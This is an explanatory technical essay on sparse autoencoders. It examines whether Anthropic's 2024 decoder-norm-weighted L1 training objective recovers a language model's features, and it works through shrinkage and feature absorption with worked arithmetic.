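# Does the decoder-norm-weighted L1 objective recover a model's true features? Shrinkage, absorption and the evidence on sparse autoencoders

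## What a sparse autoencoder is and what it would mean to recover a feature

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each direction will stand for something a person can understand, such as Arabic script or words that begin with S. SAEs are part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. In April 2024 the AI company Anthropic published a training objective for SAEs that penalises each direction's activation multiplied by the length of its vector. Whether minimising that objective recovers the units a language model computes with depends partly on which of at least three meanings of "recovers" is intended.

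### Neurons, directions and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, often hundreds or thousands long, called the activation vector. The obvious way to interpret this vector is to look at each number separately and find what makes it increase. In some parts of the network each number is the output of one neuron, so this means finding what each neuron responds to.

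Many neurons are hard to interpret because they are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly. (For now, a feature is a supposed true unit of what the model represents.) A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with *n*, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Using these directions causes interference, since one active feature looks like faint activity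 in the others. If features are rarely active, there is little interference, and a nonlinear step in the network can filter out much of it.

In their simplest experiment, they trained a tiny network to represent five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

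This shows that superposition can happen, but not that it explains polysemantic neurons in large language models. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class superposition as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons can also arise without it. Bricken and colleagues give a small example with one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features that each predict a different next token. The average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training favours the neuron that fires for two.

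SAEs also rest on a second assumption, the linear representation hypothesis. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, reduce it to two claims: a model represents several concepts at once by adding their vectors, and it represents the intensity of a concept by the scale of its vector. Together with sparsity, this gives a picture of the activation vector **x** as

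**x** ≈ **b** + *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + *f*₃**d**₃ + …

where **b** is a constant, each **d** is a direction, each *f* is the strength of one feature, and nearly all the *f*'s are zero on any given token.

How well real models fit this picture is an open question. The weak version of the hypothesis, that some concepts are linear, has decent support. Sharkey and colleagues cite work showing that the strong version, that all concepts are linear, is false for some models, and they regard the older assumption that every feature is one-dimensional as refuted. If a model represents a concept as a curve or a plane, an SAE has no single true direction to find, so we can infer little about the training objective from its failure to find one.

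### The parts of an SAE

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has one hidden layer, usually much wider than the activation vector it takes as input. Each unit in that layer is called a latent. The network processes an activation vector in two steps and then receives a score.

1. The encoder compares the vector with a template for each latent (a dot product) and adds a bias. A ReLU, the function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others alone, then gives the latent's activation. A latent fires when this is above zero.
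2. The decoder multiplies each latent's activation by that latent's decoder direction and adds up the results, plus a constant. The sum is the reconstruction. The full set of decoder directions is the dictionary.
3. The training loss is the squared distance between the vector and its reconstruction, plus a sparsity cost. In the basic design the sparsity cost is the L1 penalty: a coefficient λ times the sum of the activations.

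A toy case with three latents shows the arithmetic. The activation vector has two numbers, and the decoder directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8), all of length one. The encoder uses the same three vectors as templates, with a bias of −0.5 for each latent. The decoder's constant is zero and λ is 1.

If the input is the vector (3, 1), the dot products are 3, 1 and −2.6, and the bias lowers them to 2.5, 0.5 and −3.1. After the ReLU the activations are 2.5, 0.5 and 0, so two latents fire. The decoder returns (2.5, 0.5). The squared error is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 and the sparsity penalty is 3, so the loss is 3.5. A perfect reconstruction would need activations of 3 and 1, which would raise the loss to 4. Minimizing the loss therefore favors activations that are slightly too small, an effect called shrinkage.

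When the input is (−1.2, −1.6), which is twice the third direction, only the third latent fires, at 1.5. Three directions thus share two dimensions. The first number in the vector rises with the first latent and falls with the third, so it would look polysemantic if read alone.

Sparse autoencoders use an L1 penalty because the number of active latents, the more natural thing to penalise, stays flat under small changes to the network and so gives gradient descent no signal. But training can reduce the L1 penalty without making the activations sparser, by shrinking them and lengthening the decoder directions to compensate. Early SAEs prevented this by fixing every decoder direction at length one. Anthropic's 2024 objective uses decoder-norm weighting instead.

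Classical dictionary learning, the older field that SAEs come from, typically runs a new optimisation for each input to find the best sparse combination. Bricken and colleagues instead used a single-pass encoder, partly because it scales to billions of activation vectors. They also worried that stronger methods might extract features that the model itself cannot access. An SAE encoder has roughly the power of one of the model's own layers, so the features it finds are more plausibly ones the model uses.

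### Features and latents

The literature often uses "feature" both for the units of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and for the supposed units of the language model itself. Bricken and colleagues use it for the autoencoder's units, as do many later papers. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several distinct objects called features, including directions in activation space and the dictionary elements of an SAE. Sharkey and colleagues note that "latent" has come into use for the SAE's units because of this confusion. Researchers can inspect latents directly, but whether latents correspond to the model's features is in dispute, and calling both "features" would assume that they do.

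Researchers have not settled on a definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. They leaned towards the third, while admitting that it is slightly circular. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation predicts a concept and causally affects the concept's expression. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that a satisfying formal definition is still missing.

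### Three meanings of recovery

If a model does have true features, each with a direction and a strength on every token, then "the SAE recovers them" could mean any of three things.

The direction claim is that the SAE's decoder directions match the features' directions. The order of the latents and the lengths of the vectors don't matter. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a benchmark built on artificial data, pairs latents with features one to one to maximize total similarity, and reports the average over the pairs.

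The firing claim is that each latent fires exactly when its feature is present, and at the right strength. A latent's precision is the share of its firings on which the feature is present, and its recall is the share of the feature's appearances on which the latent fires. F1 combines the two into one number that is high only when both are high. These metrics don't measure strength, so a latent that fires exactly when its feature is present, but always at half the correct strength, still has perfect precision and recall.

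The use claim is that the model's later layers compute with this unit. It does not follow from the other two claims. An SAE is trained on activation vectors, without information about what the model does with them afterwards, so it could in principle pick up a regularity in the text that passes through the network without affecting the output. Barez and colleagues caution that even a direction that can steer a behaviour may be only one of several structures behind it.

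A latent can satisfy one claim and fail another. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *A is for Absorption*. They trained an SAE with an L1 penalty on artificial vectors made from four known features. Feature 0 was present on 25% of inputs. Feature 1 was present on 5%, always together with feature 0, just as "short" always appears with "starts with S". The SAE had four latents, one for each feature.

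The latent for feature 0 had a decoder direction that matched the feature perfectly, so it satisfies the direction claim. But it did not fire when feature 1 was present, so it fired on 20% of inputs instead of 25%. Its precision was therefore 100% and its recall 80%. The latent for feature 1 fired exactly when that feature was present, but its decoder direction was an equal sum of the two features. Because the features are unit vectors at right angles, that sum has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with each, so the latent works as a detector but fails the direction claim. The autoencoder still reconstructed its inputs perfectly. Chanin and colleagues call this pattern absorption.

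A single score for "feature recovery" can therefore mislead. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) scores directions and firing separately on artificial data. One of its controls is an SAE whose decoder directions have been shuffled among its latents. Shuffling doesn't change the set of directions, so a score that only matches directions stays the same, even though nearly every latent now fires for the wrong direction. Experiments of this kind cannot test the use claim, because the vectors are generated from a formula and there are no later layers to use them.

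### What stands in for the truth

Nobody has a list of a real language model's true features to compare an SAE's results against. Elhage and colleagues gave this as their reason for making synthetic data, and four years later Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call it the central difficulty in improving SAEs. With synthetic data the true features are known exactly, but the experimenter has chosen how they overlap and co-occur. If an SAE fails on such data, the failure is informative, because the linear assumption holds by construction and conditions favor the SAE. Success is weaker evidence that the SAE would work on a real model, because no one knows which choices of overlap and co-occurrence would match one.

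In language models, the evidence that an SAE has recovered a feature is indirect. Researchers often compare a latent with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activation vectors with human labels. If the probe detects that a token starts with S but the corresponding latent is inactive, the activation vector contained the information and the latent missed it. However, a person chose the concept, and the model may not represent it as a separate feature. Other evidence comes from intervening on latents, comparing separately trained SAEs, and having people or language models rate how interpretable a latent is.

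Bricken and colleagues' study of a latent for Arabic script combines several of these. They used an early kind of SAE, with an L1 penalty and unit-length decoder directions. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired, and 98% when its activation was above 5, so precision was good, at least at high activations. Recall was less consistent, as the latent failed to fire on the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, where another latent fired instead. To test the use claim, the researchers set the latent to zero and found that the model got worse at predicting Arabic text. They also found a close counterpart, with a correlation of 0.91, in a second model trained from a different random start. This is about as good as the evidence for an individual latent gets, and they say they picked such cases because they were easy to analyse. The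 study also leaves the direction claim untested, since there is no true Arabic direction to compare the decoder with.

Three more terms describe an SAE as a whole. L0 is the number of latents active on an input, usually reported as an average. In the toy case above, it was 2 for the first vector and 1 for the second. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activation vectors that the reconstruction captures, and it equals 1 when the reconstruction is perfect. A dead latent is one that never or almost never fires. Barez and colleagues report that dead latents can make up 10–50% of a badly tuned dictionary.

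An SAE can explain most of the variance in its data without recovering the true features. Explained variance is still the easiest of these measures to mistake for recovery, because rebuilding the vectors from so few pieces seems to require the right pieces. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested this on synthetic data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. Three later SAE variants (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) reached explained variance of 0.67 to 0.73 but found almost none of the features. None of the three is the plain L1 autoencoder, so the result does not show that the L1 objective fails to recover features.

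The fourth term is feature splitting, the replacement of one general latent in a small SAE by several narrower ones in a larger SAE. When Bricken and colleagues enlarged their dictionary from 512 latents to 4,096, three latents replaced a single one for base64 (a way of writing binary data as letters and digits): one mostly for letters, one mostly for digits, and one for strings that encode ordinary text. The dictionary with 16,384 latents had many more for base64. They conjecture that an unlimited dictionary would return some ideal set of features, and that smaller ones return coarse summaries of it. If so, a latent in a small SAE can be perfectly interpretable without matching any single true feature. Alternatively, the model may have features at several levels of generality, as with "starts with S" and "short", and an SAE would then need to keep the general latent alongside the narrow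 ones.

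## The training objective and why it weights by decoder norm

Anthropic's interpretability team published the weighted objective in "Update on how we train SAEs", a short note in the April 2024 issue of its *Circuits Updates*. The team asks readers to treat everything in that issue like early results a colleague shares at a lab meeting. Anthropic nevertheless used the objective soon afterwards in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, its study of Claude 3 Sonnet.

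The SAE itself has the basic design. For an activation vector **x**, latent *i* has the activation

*f*ᵢ = ReLU(**e**ᵢ · **x** + *a*ᵢ)

where **e**ᵢ is the latent's encoder template and *a*ᵢ is its bias. The decoder returns the reconstruction

**x̂** = **b** + *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + *f*₃**d**₃ + …

and training minimises the average, over all the activation vectors in the dataset, of

‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ(*f*₁‖**d**₁‖ + *f*₂‖**d**₂‖ + *f*₃‖**d**₃‖ + …)

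The double bars stand for the length (L2 norm) of a vector. The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is the L1 penalty weighted by decoder norm. The penalty on each latent is λ times the length of the vector it adds to the reconstruction. For example, a latent that fires at 2 with a decoder vector of length 3 adds a vector of length 6, so its penalty is 6λ.

### The loophole in a plain L1 penalty

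Suppose instead that the penalty is the plain sum of the activations, and that decoder vectors can have any length. Take a latent that fires at 2 with a decoder vector of length one. Halving its template and bias halves its activation to 1, and doubling its decoder vector then keeps the reconstruction the same. The latent still fires on the same inputs, but its penalty is half as large. Training can repeat this indefinitely, halving the latent's penalty each time.

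In the toy case with the input (3, 1), decoder vectors of length one and λ = 1 gave a penalty of 3 and a loss of 3.5. Without the decoder-norm weighting, making every decoder vector ten times longer and every activation ten times smaller reduces the penalty to 0.3 and the loss to 0.8. A perfect reconstruction then needs activations of only 0.3 and 0.1, for a loss of 0.4. As the decoder vectors grow and the activations shrink, the penalty tends to zero, and so does the pressure to use few latents.

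Sparse coding, an older form of dictionary learning, has the same problem. *Non-negative sparse coding* notes that the sparsity term then has no effect on the solution, and mentions two early remedies. Olshausen and Field held the variance of each coefficient constant, while Harpur fixed the lengths of the dictionary vectors. *Online Learning for Matrix Factorization and Sparse Coding* (2009) describes a third remedy as common practice, which is to limit each vector's length to at most one. This works much like fixing the length, since a latent with a shorter decoder vector could reduce its sparsity penalty by lengthening the vector.

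In 2023, Bricken and colleagues followed Harpur's approach and gave every decoder vector a length of exactly one. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) used the same constraint for its baseline SAEs and gave the loophole as the reason.

Decoder-norm weighting closes the loophole without constraining the decoder norms. If a latent's activation halves and its decoder vector doubles in length, the product *f*ᵢ‖**d**ᵢ‖ doesn't change, so neither does the penalty. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) calls it the reparameterisation-invariant L1 penalty because it is the same for any two sets of weights that differ only by this kind of rescaling.

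### Why the two remedies have the same minima

For a ReLU encoder, the weighted objective is the unit-norm L1 objective in different coordinates. The proof uses the fact that multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number.

Given any SAE whose decoder vectors **d**ᵢ have positive lengths *n*ᵢ, we can build a second SAE from it as follows.

1. Multiply each encoder template and each encoder bias by *n*ᵢ. The new activation is then *n*ᵢ*f*ᵢ. It is zero exactly when the old one was, so the same latents fire on every input.
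2. Divide each decoder vector by *n*ᵢ, so that its length is one. The latent now adds (*n*ᵢ*f*ᵢ)(**d**ᵢ/*n*ᵢ) = *f*ᵢ**d**ᵢ to the reconstruction, the same vector as before.
3. Compare the costs. The plain L1 penalty on the new SAE is λ times the sum of the *n*ᵢ*f*ᵢ, which is the weighted penalty on the old one.

The two SAEs have the same reconstruction error and the same penalty, so they have the same loss. Conversely, any SAE with unit-length decoder vectors is a valid solution to the weighted problem, because its weights all equal one. The lowest achievable loss is therefore the same in both problems. Each best unit-norm SAE corresponds to a family of best SAEs under the weighted loss, one for every choice of decoder lengths, and all of them compute the same thing. A latent whose decoder vector has length zero adds nothing to the reconstruction or the penalty, so a latent that never fires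 can replace it. The same correspondence holds for local minima, the points where training can get stuck, as long as no decoder vector has length zero.

Suppose that before conversion a latent has decoder vector (2, 0), template (0.5, 0) and bias −0.25. On the input (3, 1), it fires at 1.25, adds (2.5, 0) to the reconstruction and has a penalty of 2.5λ. After conversion, the decoder vector and template are both (1, 0), and the bias is −0.5. On the same input, the latent fires at 2.5, adds (2.5, 0) and has a penalty of 2.5λ, as in the original toy case.

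Anthropic does this conversion after training to simplify its analysis code. In its note, it treats *f*ᵢ‖**d**ᵢ‖, rather than *f*ᵢ, as the latent's real activation. Outside neural networks, *Convex Sparse Matrix Factorizations* (2008) had already derived a similar equivalence between constraining dictionary elements to unit norm and penalising the norms of the coefficients, for factorisations with no encoder.

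Minimising the April 2024 objective therefore recovers a model's features if and only if minimising the unit-norm L1 objective does. If the minimum of one has shrunken activations or absorbs a general latent into a specific one, so does the minimum of the other. Results on unit-norm L1 autoencoders, such as Bricken and colleagues' study of the Arabic-script latent, are also evidence about the April 2024 objective.

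The equivalence fails if the loss contains another term that depends on the scale of the weights. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) adds a penalty on the sizes of the encoder and decoder weights, and notes that with unit-norm decoder vectors the squared version of this penalty acts only on the encoder. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) adds a penalty on the encoder biases, which the conversion would change. Anthropic's April recipe has no weight decay, so the proof applies to it directly.

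The proof also doesn't cover SAEs with a different rule for sparsity. A TopK autoencoder keeps the *K* largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so rescaling one latent can change which latents it keeps. When Anthropic later compared SAE variants in a post on the Transformer Circuits Thread, it left decoder norms unconstrained for a Gated SAE but not for a TopK one. JumpReLU SAEs, as Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues train them, use a penalty on the number of active latents rather than the size of their activations. Shrinking the activations and enlarging the decoder norms to compensate therefore doesn't lower the penalty, but the loss has a different minimum from the decoder-norm-weighted L1 loss.

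Values of λ from different papers also can't be compared directly if the papers scale the squared error differently. Bricken and colleagues averaged the squared error over the entries of the activation vector, while the April loss sums it. Their vectors had 512 entries, so a coefficient of 0.01 in their loss is equivalent to about 5 in a summed loss on the same data.

### What can differ is the path of training

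Gradient descent moves toward a minimum in many small steps, and two formulations of the same problem can lead it to different solutions.

The unit-norm constraint requires each decoder vector to have length one, but training steps change that length. Bricken and colleagues first reset each vector to length one after every step. This interfered with the optimiser, Adam, which chooses its steps using a running record of past gradients, because the record included changes in length that the reset then cancelled. When they removed the part of the gradient that pointed along each decoder vector before taking the step, the total loss fell by a small but real amount. Both the reset and other methods remain in use. *PhysSAE* (2026), which trains SAEs on neural networks that solve physics equations, resets the vectors after each step, while *Steered Generation* divides each vector by its length whenever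 the decoder uses it.

The weighted loss needs none of this. It also lets decoder vectors start short, which makes their direction easier to change. At Anthropic's suggested starting length of 0.1, a small sideways step turns a vector about ten times as far as the same step would at length 1. Anthropic reports no experiment that isolates this effect, so it is unclear how much it matters.

The most visible difference may be in the number of dead latents. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (February 2024) suggested that the L1 penalty made latents stop firing before they found a useful direction. A latent whose decoder direction doesn't yet help the reconstruction still incurs the penalty every time it fires, so training pushes its activation down. Once it stops firing altogether, the ReLU passes no gradient back to it, and it can't recover unless other changes make it fire again.

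In 2023, Bricken and colleagues dealt with this by resampling. At four points in training, they found the latents that had not fired in the last 12,500 steps and pointed each one at an input that the SAE was reconstructing badly. Resampling helped, but it caused sudden jumps in the loss, and doing it too often made training diverge.

*Jumping Ahead*, by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, comes closest to comparing the two penalties directly. They trained Gated SAEs with 131,000 latents on 8 billion tokens' worth of activations from Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model. Some used the original L1 penalty, unit-norm decoder vectors and resampling, while others used the weighted penalty, free norms and no resampling. The two kinds reached a similar trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction accuracy. But at layer 20, about 40% of the latents trained with the original loss were dead despite resampling,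 while the weighted version avoided dead latents without it.

We would expect this from two losses with the same minima but different training paths. But it isn't a clean test, because a Gated SAE applies the L1 penalty only to the part of the encoder that decides which latents fire, and the researchers changed an auxiliary loss term along with the penalty. In the same study, dropping the unit-norm constraint from JumpReLU SAEs didn't change the trade-off, so free norms alone don't seem to improve reconstruction.

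### The April 2024 recipe

Anthropic changed much more than the penalty between 2023 and 2024. In the March 2024 issue of *Circuits Updates*, it reported that new changes and bug fixes had made several of its earlier training tricks unnecessary. The April note describes the resulting setup.

| | Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | Anthropic, April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder vectors | Length fixed at one | Any length |
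| Sparsity penalty | Sum of activations | Sum of activations times decoder lengths |
| Input to the encoder | Activation vector minus the decoder's constant | Activation vector |
| Encoder weights at the start | Random | Copied from the decoder |
| Training steps | 1 million | About 200,000 |
| Activation vectors per step | 8,192 | 2,048 or 4,096 |
| Dead latents | Resampled at four points | No resampling |

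Subtracting a constant from the encoder's input has the same effect as adjusting each encoder bias, so this change of coordinates also leaves the set of possible SAEs the same.

Before training, Anthropic multiplies the whole dataset by one number so that the average length of an activation vector is √*n*, where *n* is the number of entries in the vector. This makes a given value of λ comparable across models of different sizes. Without the scaling, doubling the length of every activation vector would quadruple the squared error but only double the penalty, halving λ's relative effect. The suggested default for λ is 5.

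λ starts at zero and rises linearly to its final value over the first 5% of training steps, or 10,000 of the default 200,000. This gradual increase fits the February diagnosis that the penalty was killing latents too early, although the April note doesn't give that as the reason. The learning rate is 0.00005 for most of the run and falls to zero over the last 20%.

Fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training, meaning they had not fired on 10 million samples. Anthropic therefore dropped resampling and "ghost grads", an extra gradient meant to revive dead latents. The team believed that the free decoder norms and weighted penalty were the most important change, but said it had not tested every decision separately. The low number of dead latents is a result of the whole recipe, so it can't be used to measure how much the penalty contributed.

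The recipe also made larger dictionaries practical. With the 2023 setup, SAEs with many latents frequently had higher loss, many dead latents or many near-copies of the same latent. With the new recipe, Anthropic trained SAEs with several million latents, and the loss kept falling as the dictionary grew. Since the two penalties have the same minima, any improvement at the same dictionary size and on the same data must come from better optimisation.

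### The results for 131,072 latents

The April note gives results for three sites in two small language models, one with a single layer and one with four. Two of the sites are MLPs, the blocks of neurons inside a layer. The third is the residual stream, the running total that carries information from layer to layer. Each SAE had 131,072 latents and trained for 200,000 steps.

| Site | λ | L0 | Normalised squared error | Loss recovered |
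|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer model, MLP | 2 | 99.6 | 0.031 | 98.3% |
| | 5 | 38.7 | 0.066 | 96.4% |
| | 10 | 20.1 | 0.131 | 91.4% |
| Four-layer model, MLP | 2 | 264.0 | 0.068 | 96.8% |
| | 5 | 69.9 | 0.125 | 92.9% |
| | 10 | 26.5 | 0.185 | 88.4% |
| Four-layer model, residual stream | 2 | 81.6 | 0.095 | 95.7% |
| | 5 | 33.2 | 0.163 | 90.4% |
| | 10 | 8.7 | 0.255 | 83.9% |

"Loss recovered" measures how well the language model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the real activation vector. On the usual scale, set out in Rajamanoharan and colleagues' paper on Gated SAEs, a perfect reconstruction scores 100% and a vector of zeros scores 0%. Bricken and colleagues warn that removing an MLP entirely may be an especially bad baseline, which would make these percentages look too good.

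In the residual stream, raising λ from 2 to 10 cuts the average number of active latents from 81.6 to 8.7, while the error rises from 0.095 to 0.255. λ is meant to control this tradeoff, but the change in active latents makes it harder to claim that latents fire exactly when their features are present. If each token has a definite set of features, at most one of these three SAEs can fire exactly one latent per feature. We can't tell which one from the loss because, as Anthropic notes elsewhere in the April issue, losses with different values of λ are not comparable. The team chose λ by looking at which latents were most useful for interpretability.

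Even at a fixed λ, two SAEs with almost the same loss can differ substantially in how many latents are active (L0), and so in how many features they identify in the same text. Anthropic describes cases in which training for twice as long with half as many latents changed both the squared error and the L1 penalty by less than 1% but lowered L0 by 30%.

### Lower loss was the aim

Anthropic claimed that the April recipe lowered the loss. The team generally adopted a change if it consistently cut the loss by at least 1%, or if it simplified training without much changing the loss. The team acknowledged in its note that this work "didn't grapple with loss not being the ultimate objective we care about". The note reports no test of whether the new latents were more interpretable or closer to the model's own features, though a separate note in the same issue describes a preliminary experiment on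 whether rescaling latents affects the model's predictions.

In a companion note on how SAE training scales with computing power, Anthropic's team called the loss a useful proxy in the absence of a gold standard for judging dictionaries. The team also warned that the link between loss and usefulness is imperfect and may break down at large scale. It had already seen a related proxy fail. In February, it had reported that a penalty that levels off for strongly active latents gave better reconstructions at the same L0, often by a wide margin. But the latents were much harder to interpret, and the team put the idea aside.

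The April note also lists shrinkage as a problem that still needs work. Decoder-norm weighting could not have solved it, because the weighted loss penalizes the size of each latent's contribution exactly as the unit-norm loss does. The note suggests that extra training after the main run might help. Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues describe the JumpReLU-based setup that Anthropic later adopted.

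## What the mathematics predicts at the minimum of the loss

Anthropic judged its recipe by how far it lowered the loss. But a short calculation on simple inputs shows that the SAE with the lowest possible loss differs from the true dictionary. Its latents fire too weakly, and its general latents don't fire when specific ones do. The L1 penalty causes both distortions, even when every feature is exactly linear and training reaches the minimum of the loss.

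The calculations below assume that every decoder vector has length one. This loses no generality, because the weighted objective has the same minima as the unit-norm one. They also assume that the decoder bias is zero unless stated otherwise.

### Shrinkage

Suppose an activation vector contains a single feature of strength *s*, and one latent's decoder direction matches that feature exactly. If the latent fires at *a*, the reconstruction is too short by *s* − *a*, and the loss is

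(*s* − *a*)² + λ*a*.

As *a* increases, the first term falls at a rate of 2(*s* − *a*) and the second rises at a rate of λ. The two rates are equal at *a* = *s* − λ/2. An activation can't be negative, so if *s* is below λ/2, the loss is lowest when the latent is off.

With Anthropic's default of λ = 5, the penalty lowers the activation of every isolated latent by 2.5, stopping at zero. A feature of strength 10 gets an activation of 7.5, one of strength 3 gets 0.5, and one of strength 2 gets 0. Anthropic's preprocessing gives a vector with 512 entries an average length of about 22.6, so a feature's strength must exceed about 11% of that length before its latent fires.

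An ordinary encoder can produce these values exactly. It needs the feature's direction as its template and a bias of −λ/2, which is why the toy case with λ = 1 had biases of −0.5.

Shrinkage subtracts the same amount from each activation, so multiplying a latent's activations by a constant doesn't undo it. Getting from 7.5 back to 10 takes a factor of 1.33, but getting from 0.5 back to 3 takes a factor of 6, and no factor can restore the feature of strength 2, because its activation is now zero. Shrinkage therefore doesn't affect the direction claim, but it undermines the firing claim because the strengths are wrong and a feature's weakest appearances are missing.

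### Shrinkage when several latents overlap

When several latents fire together, the best activation for each depends on the others. At the minimum, the input minus the reconstruction has a dot product of exactly λ/2 with the direction of every active latent. If the dot product were larger for some latent, raising that latent's activation would reduce the loss, and if it were smaller, lowering the activation would reduce the loss.

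Write **s** for the list of true strengths, **a** for the list of activations, **1** for a list of ones, and *G* for the Gram matrix, the table of dot products between the active latents' directions. If the right latents fire, the rule above becomes

**a** = **s** − (λ/2) *G*⁻¹**1**.

For directions at right angles, *G* is the identity matrix and each latent loses λ/2, as before. For two latents whose directions have cosine *c*, each loses λ/(2(1 + *c*)). At λ = 5, each loses 1.7 when *c* is 0.5 and 5 when *c* is −0.5. Latents that point partly against each other shrink most, because the L1 penalty also applies to the activation each uses to cancel part of the other.

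With three or more latents, one activation can even be too large. Suppose the middle latent has a cosine of 0.6 with each of two others, which are orthogonal to each other, and all three features have strength 10. The best activations at λ = 5 are about 6.4, 11.8 and 6.4. The middle activation is too large because one unit of it supplies 0.6 units of each neighbour's direction, 1.2 in total, for a penalty of only one unit. Shrinkage therefore depends on which other latents are firing, so a user can't correct it by adding back a fixed amount.

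Finding the best activations for a fixed dictionary is known in statistics as the lasso problem. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) describes SAE training as fitting an encoder to approximate the lasso solution in one step. This is hard when active directions nearly coincide or nearly cancel, because *G* is then nearly singular and a small change in the input can greatly change the best activations. An encoder with one fixed template and one fixed bias per latent can't apply a different correction for each set of active latents, so a real SAE usually won't reach even the shrunken optimum exactly.

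### Absorption

Suppose a parent feature, such as "starts with S", has unit direction **p**, and a child feature, such as "short", has unit direction **q** at right angles to **p**. The child never appears without the parent. Both have strength 10, and λ = 5.

An SAE that has learned the true directions uses two latents whenever the child is present. Each fires at 7.5 and adds 43.75 to the loss (a penalty of 37.5 and a squared error of 6.25), for a total of 87.5. The SAE could instead give the child's latent a decoder direction halfway between **p** and **q**. The input 10**p** + 10**q** has length 14.1, so this single latent fires at 11.6, and the loss falls to 64.5.

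The single latent has a lower loss because of the triangle inequality, which states that a straight path between two points is never longer than a path with a corner. The L1 penalty adds up the lengths of the pieces, so it is smallest when one piece points straight at the input. For features of strength 1, ignoring shrinkage, the penalty is 2λ with two pieces and √2 λ, or about 1.41λ, with one. Shrinkage narrows the gap a little, because firing too weakly lowers the loss by λ²/4 for each latent used. For λ below 2, the single latent's loss is still lower, by 0.586λ − λ²/4.

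The parent's latent now has to stop firing when the child is present, because the merged latent already supplies the parent's direction and supplying it twice would increase both the error and the penalty. Changing the parent latent's encoder template from **p** to **p** − **q** can achieve this. The latent then fires when the parent is present alone and gives zero when both features are present with equal strength. Its decoder direction stays correct. Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in their four-latent experiment, including the child latent's cosine of 0.71 with each feature.

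The saving depends on the angle between the two directions. The losses below include shrinkage, again with strengths of 10 and λ = 5.

| Angle between parent and child | Loss with two latents | Loss with one merged latent | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 93.3 | 90.3 | 3% |
| 60° | 91.7 | 80.4 | 12% |
| 90° | 87.5 | 64.5 | 26% |
| 120° | 75.0 | 43.8 | 42% |

If the model stores a child feature in nearly the same direction as its parent, absorption reduces the L1 penalty only slightly. But it reduces the L0 count from two active latents to one, whatever the angle between the features. TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders control this count, so replacing the L1 penalty with one of them removes shrinkage but leaves an incentive to absorb.

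### How firm the prediction is

Chanin and colleagues prove in an appendix that absorption lowers the loss. They assume features at right angles with strength 1, an encoder without biases, and a child latent whose decoder vector is **q** + δ**p**, where δ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The parent latent's template is **p** − δ**q**. Reconstruction is perfect for every δ, but when the child feature is present, the two activations sum to 2 − δ, which falls from 2 to 1 as absorption increases.

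Their proof uses the plain L1 penalty and lets the child's decoder vector grow from length 1 to length √2. The plain penalty ignores that growth, which accounts for part of the reduction they find. Decoder-norm weighting includes it, making the penalty 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²). This still falls continuously from 2 to about 1.41 as δ goes from 0 to 1, so their conclusion holds for Anthropic's objective, with a little over half the reduction.

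The proof compares SAEs within one family, but the triangle inequality shows that no other SAE can have a lower loss than the absorbed one on the two-feature data. In any SAE, the lengths of the latents' contributions add up to at least the length of the reconstruction. The loss on an input of length *L* (above λ/2) therefore can't be lower than λ*L* − λ²/4, the loss of a single latent pointing straight at the input. The absorbed SAE has one such latent for parent-only inputs and another for inputs with both features, so it reaches this bound on every input. A better optimiser or longer training wouldn't recover the true directions, because they aren't the minimum of the loss.

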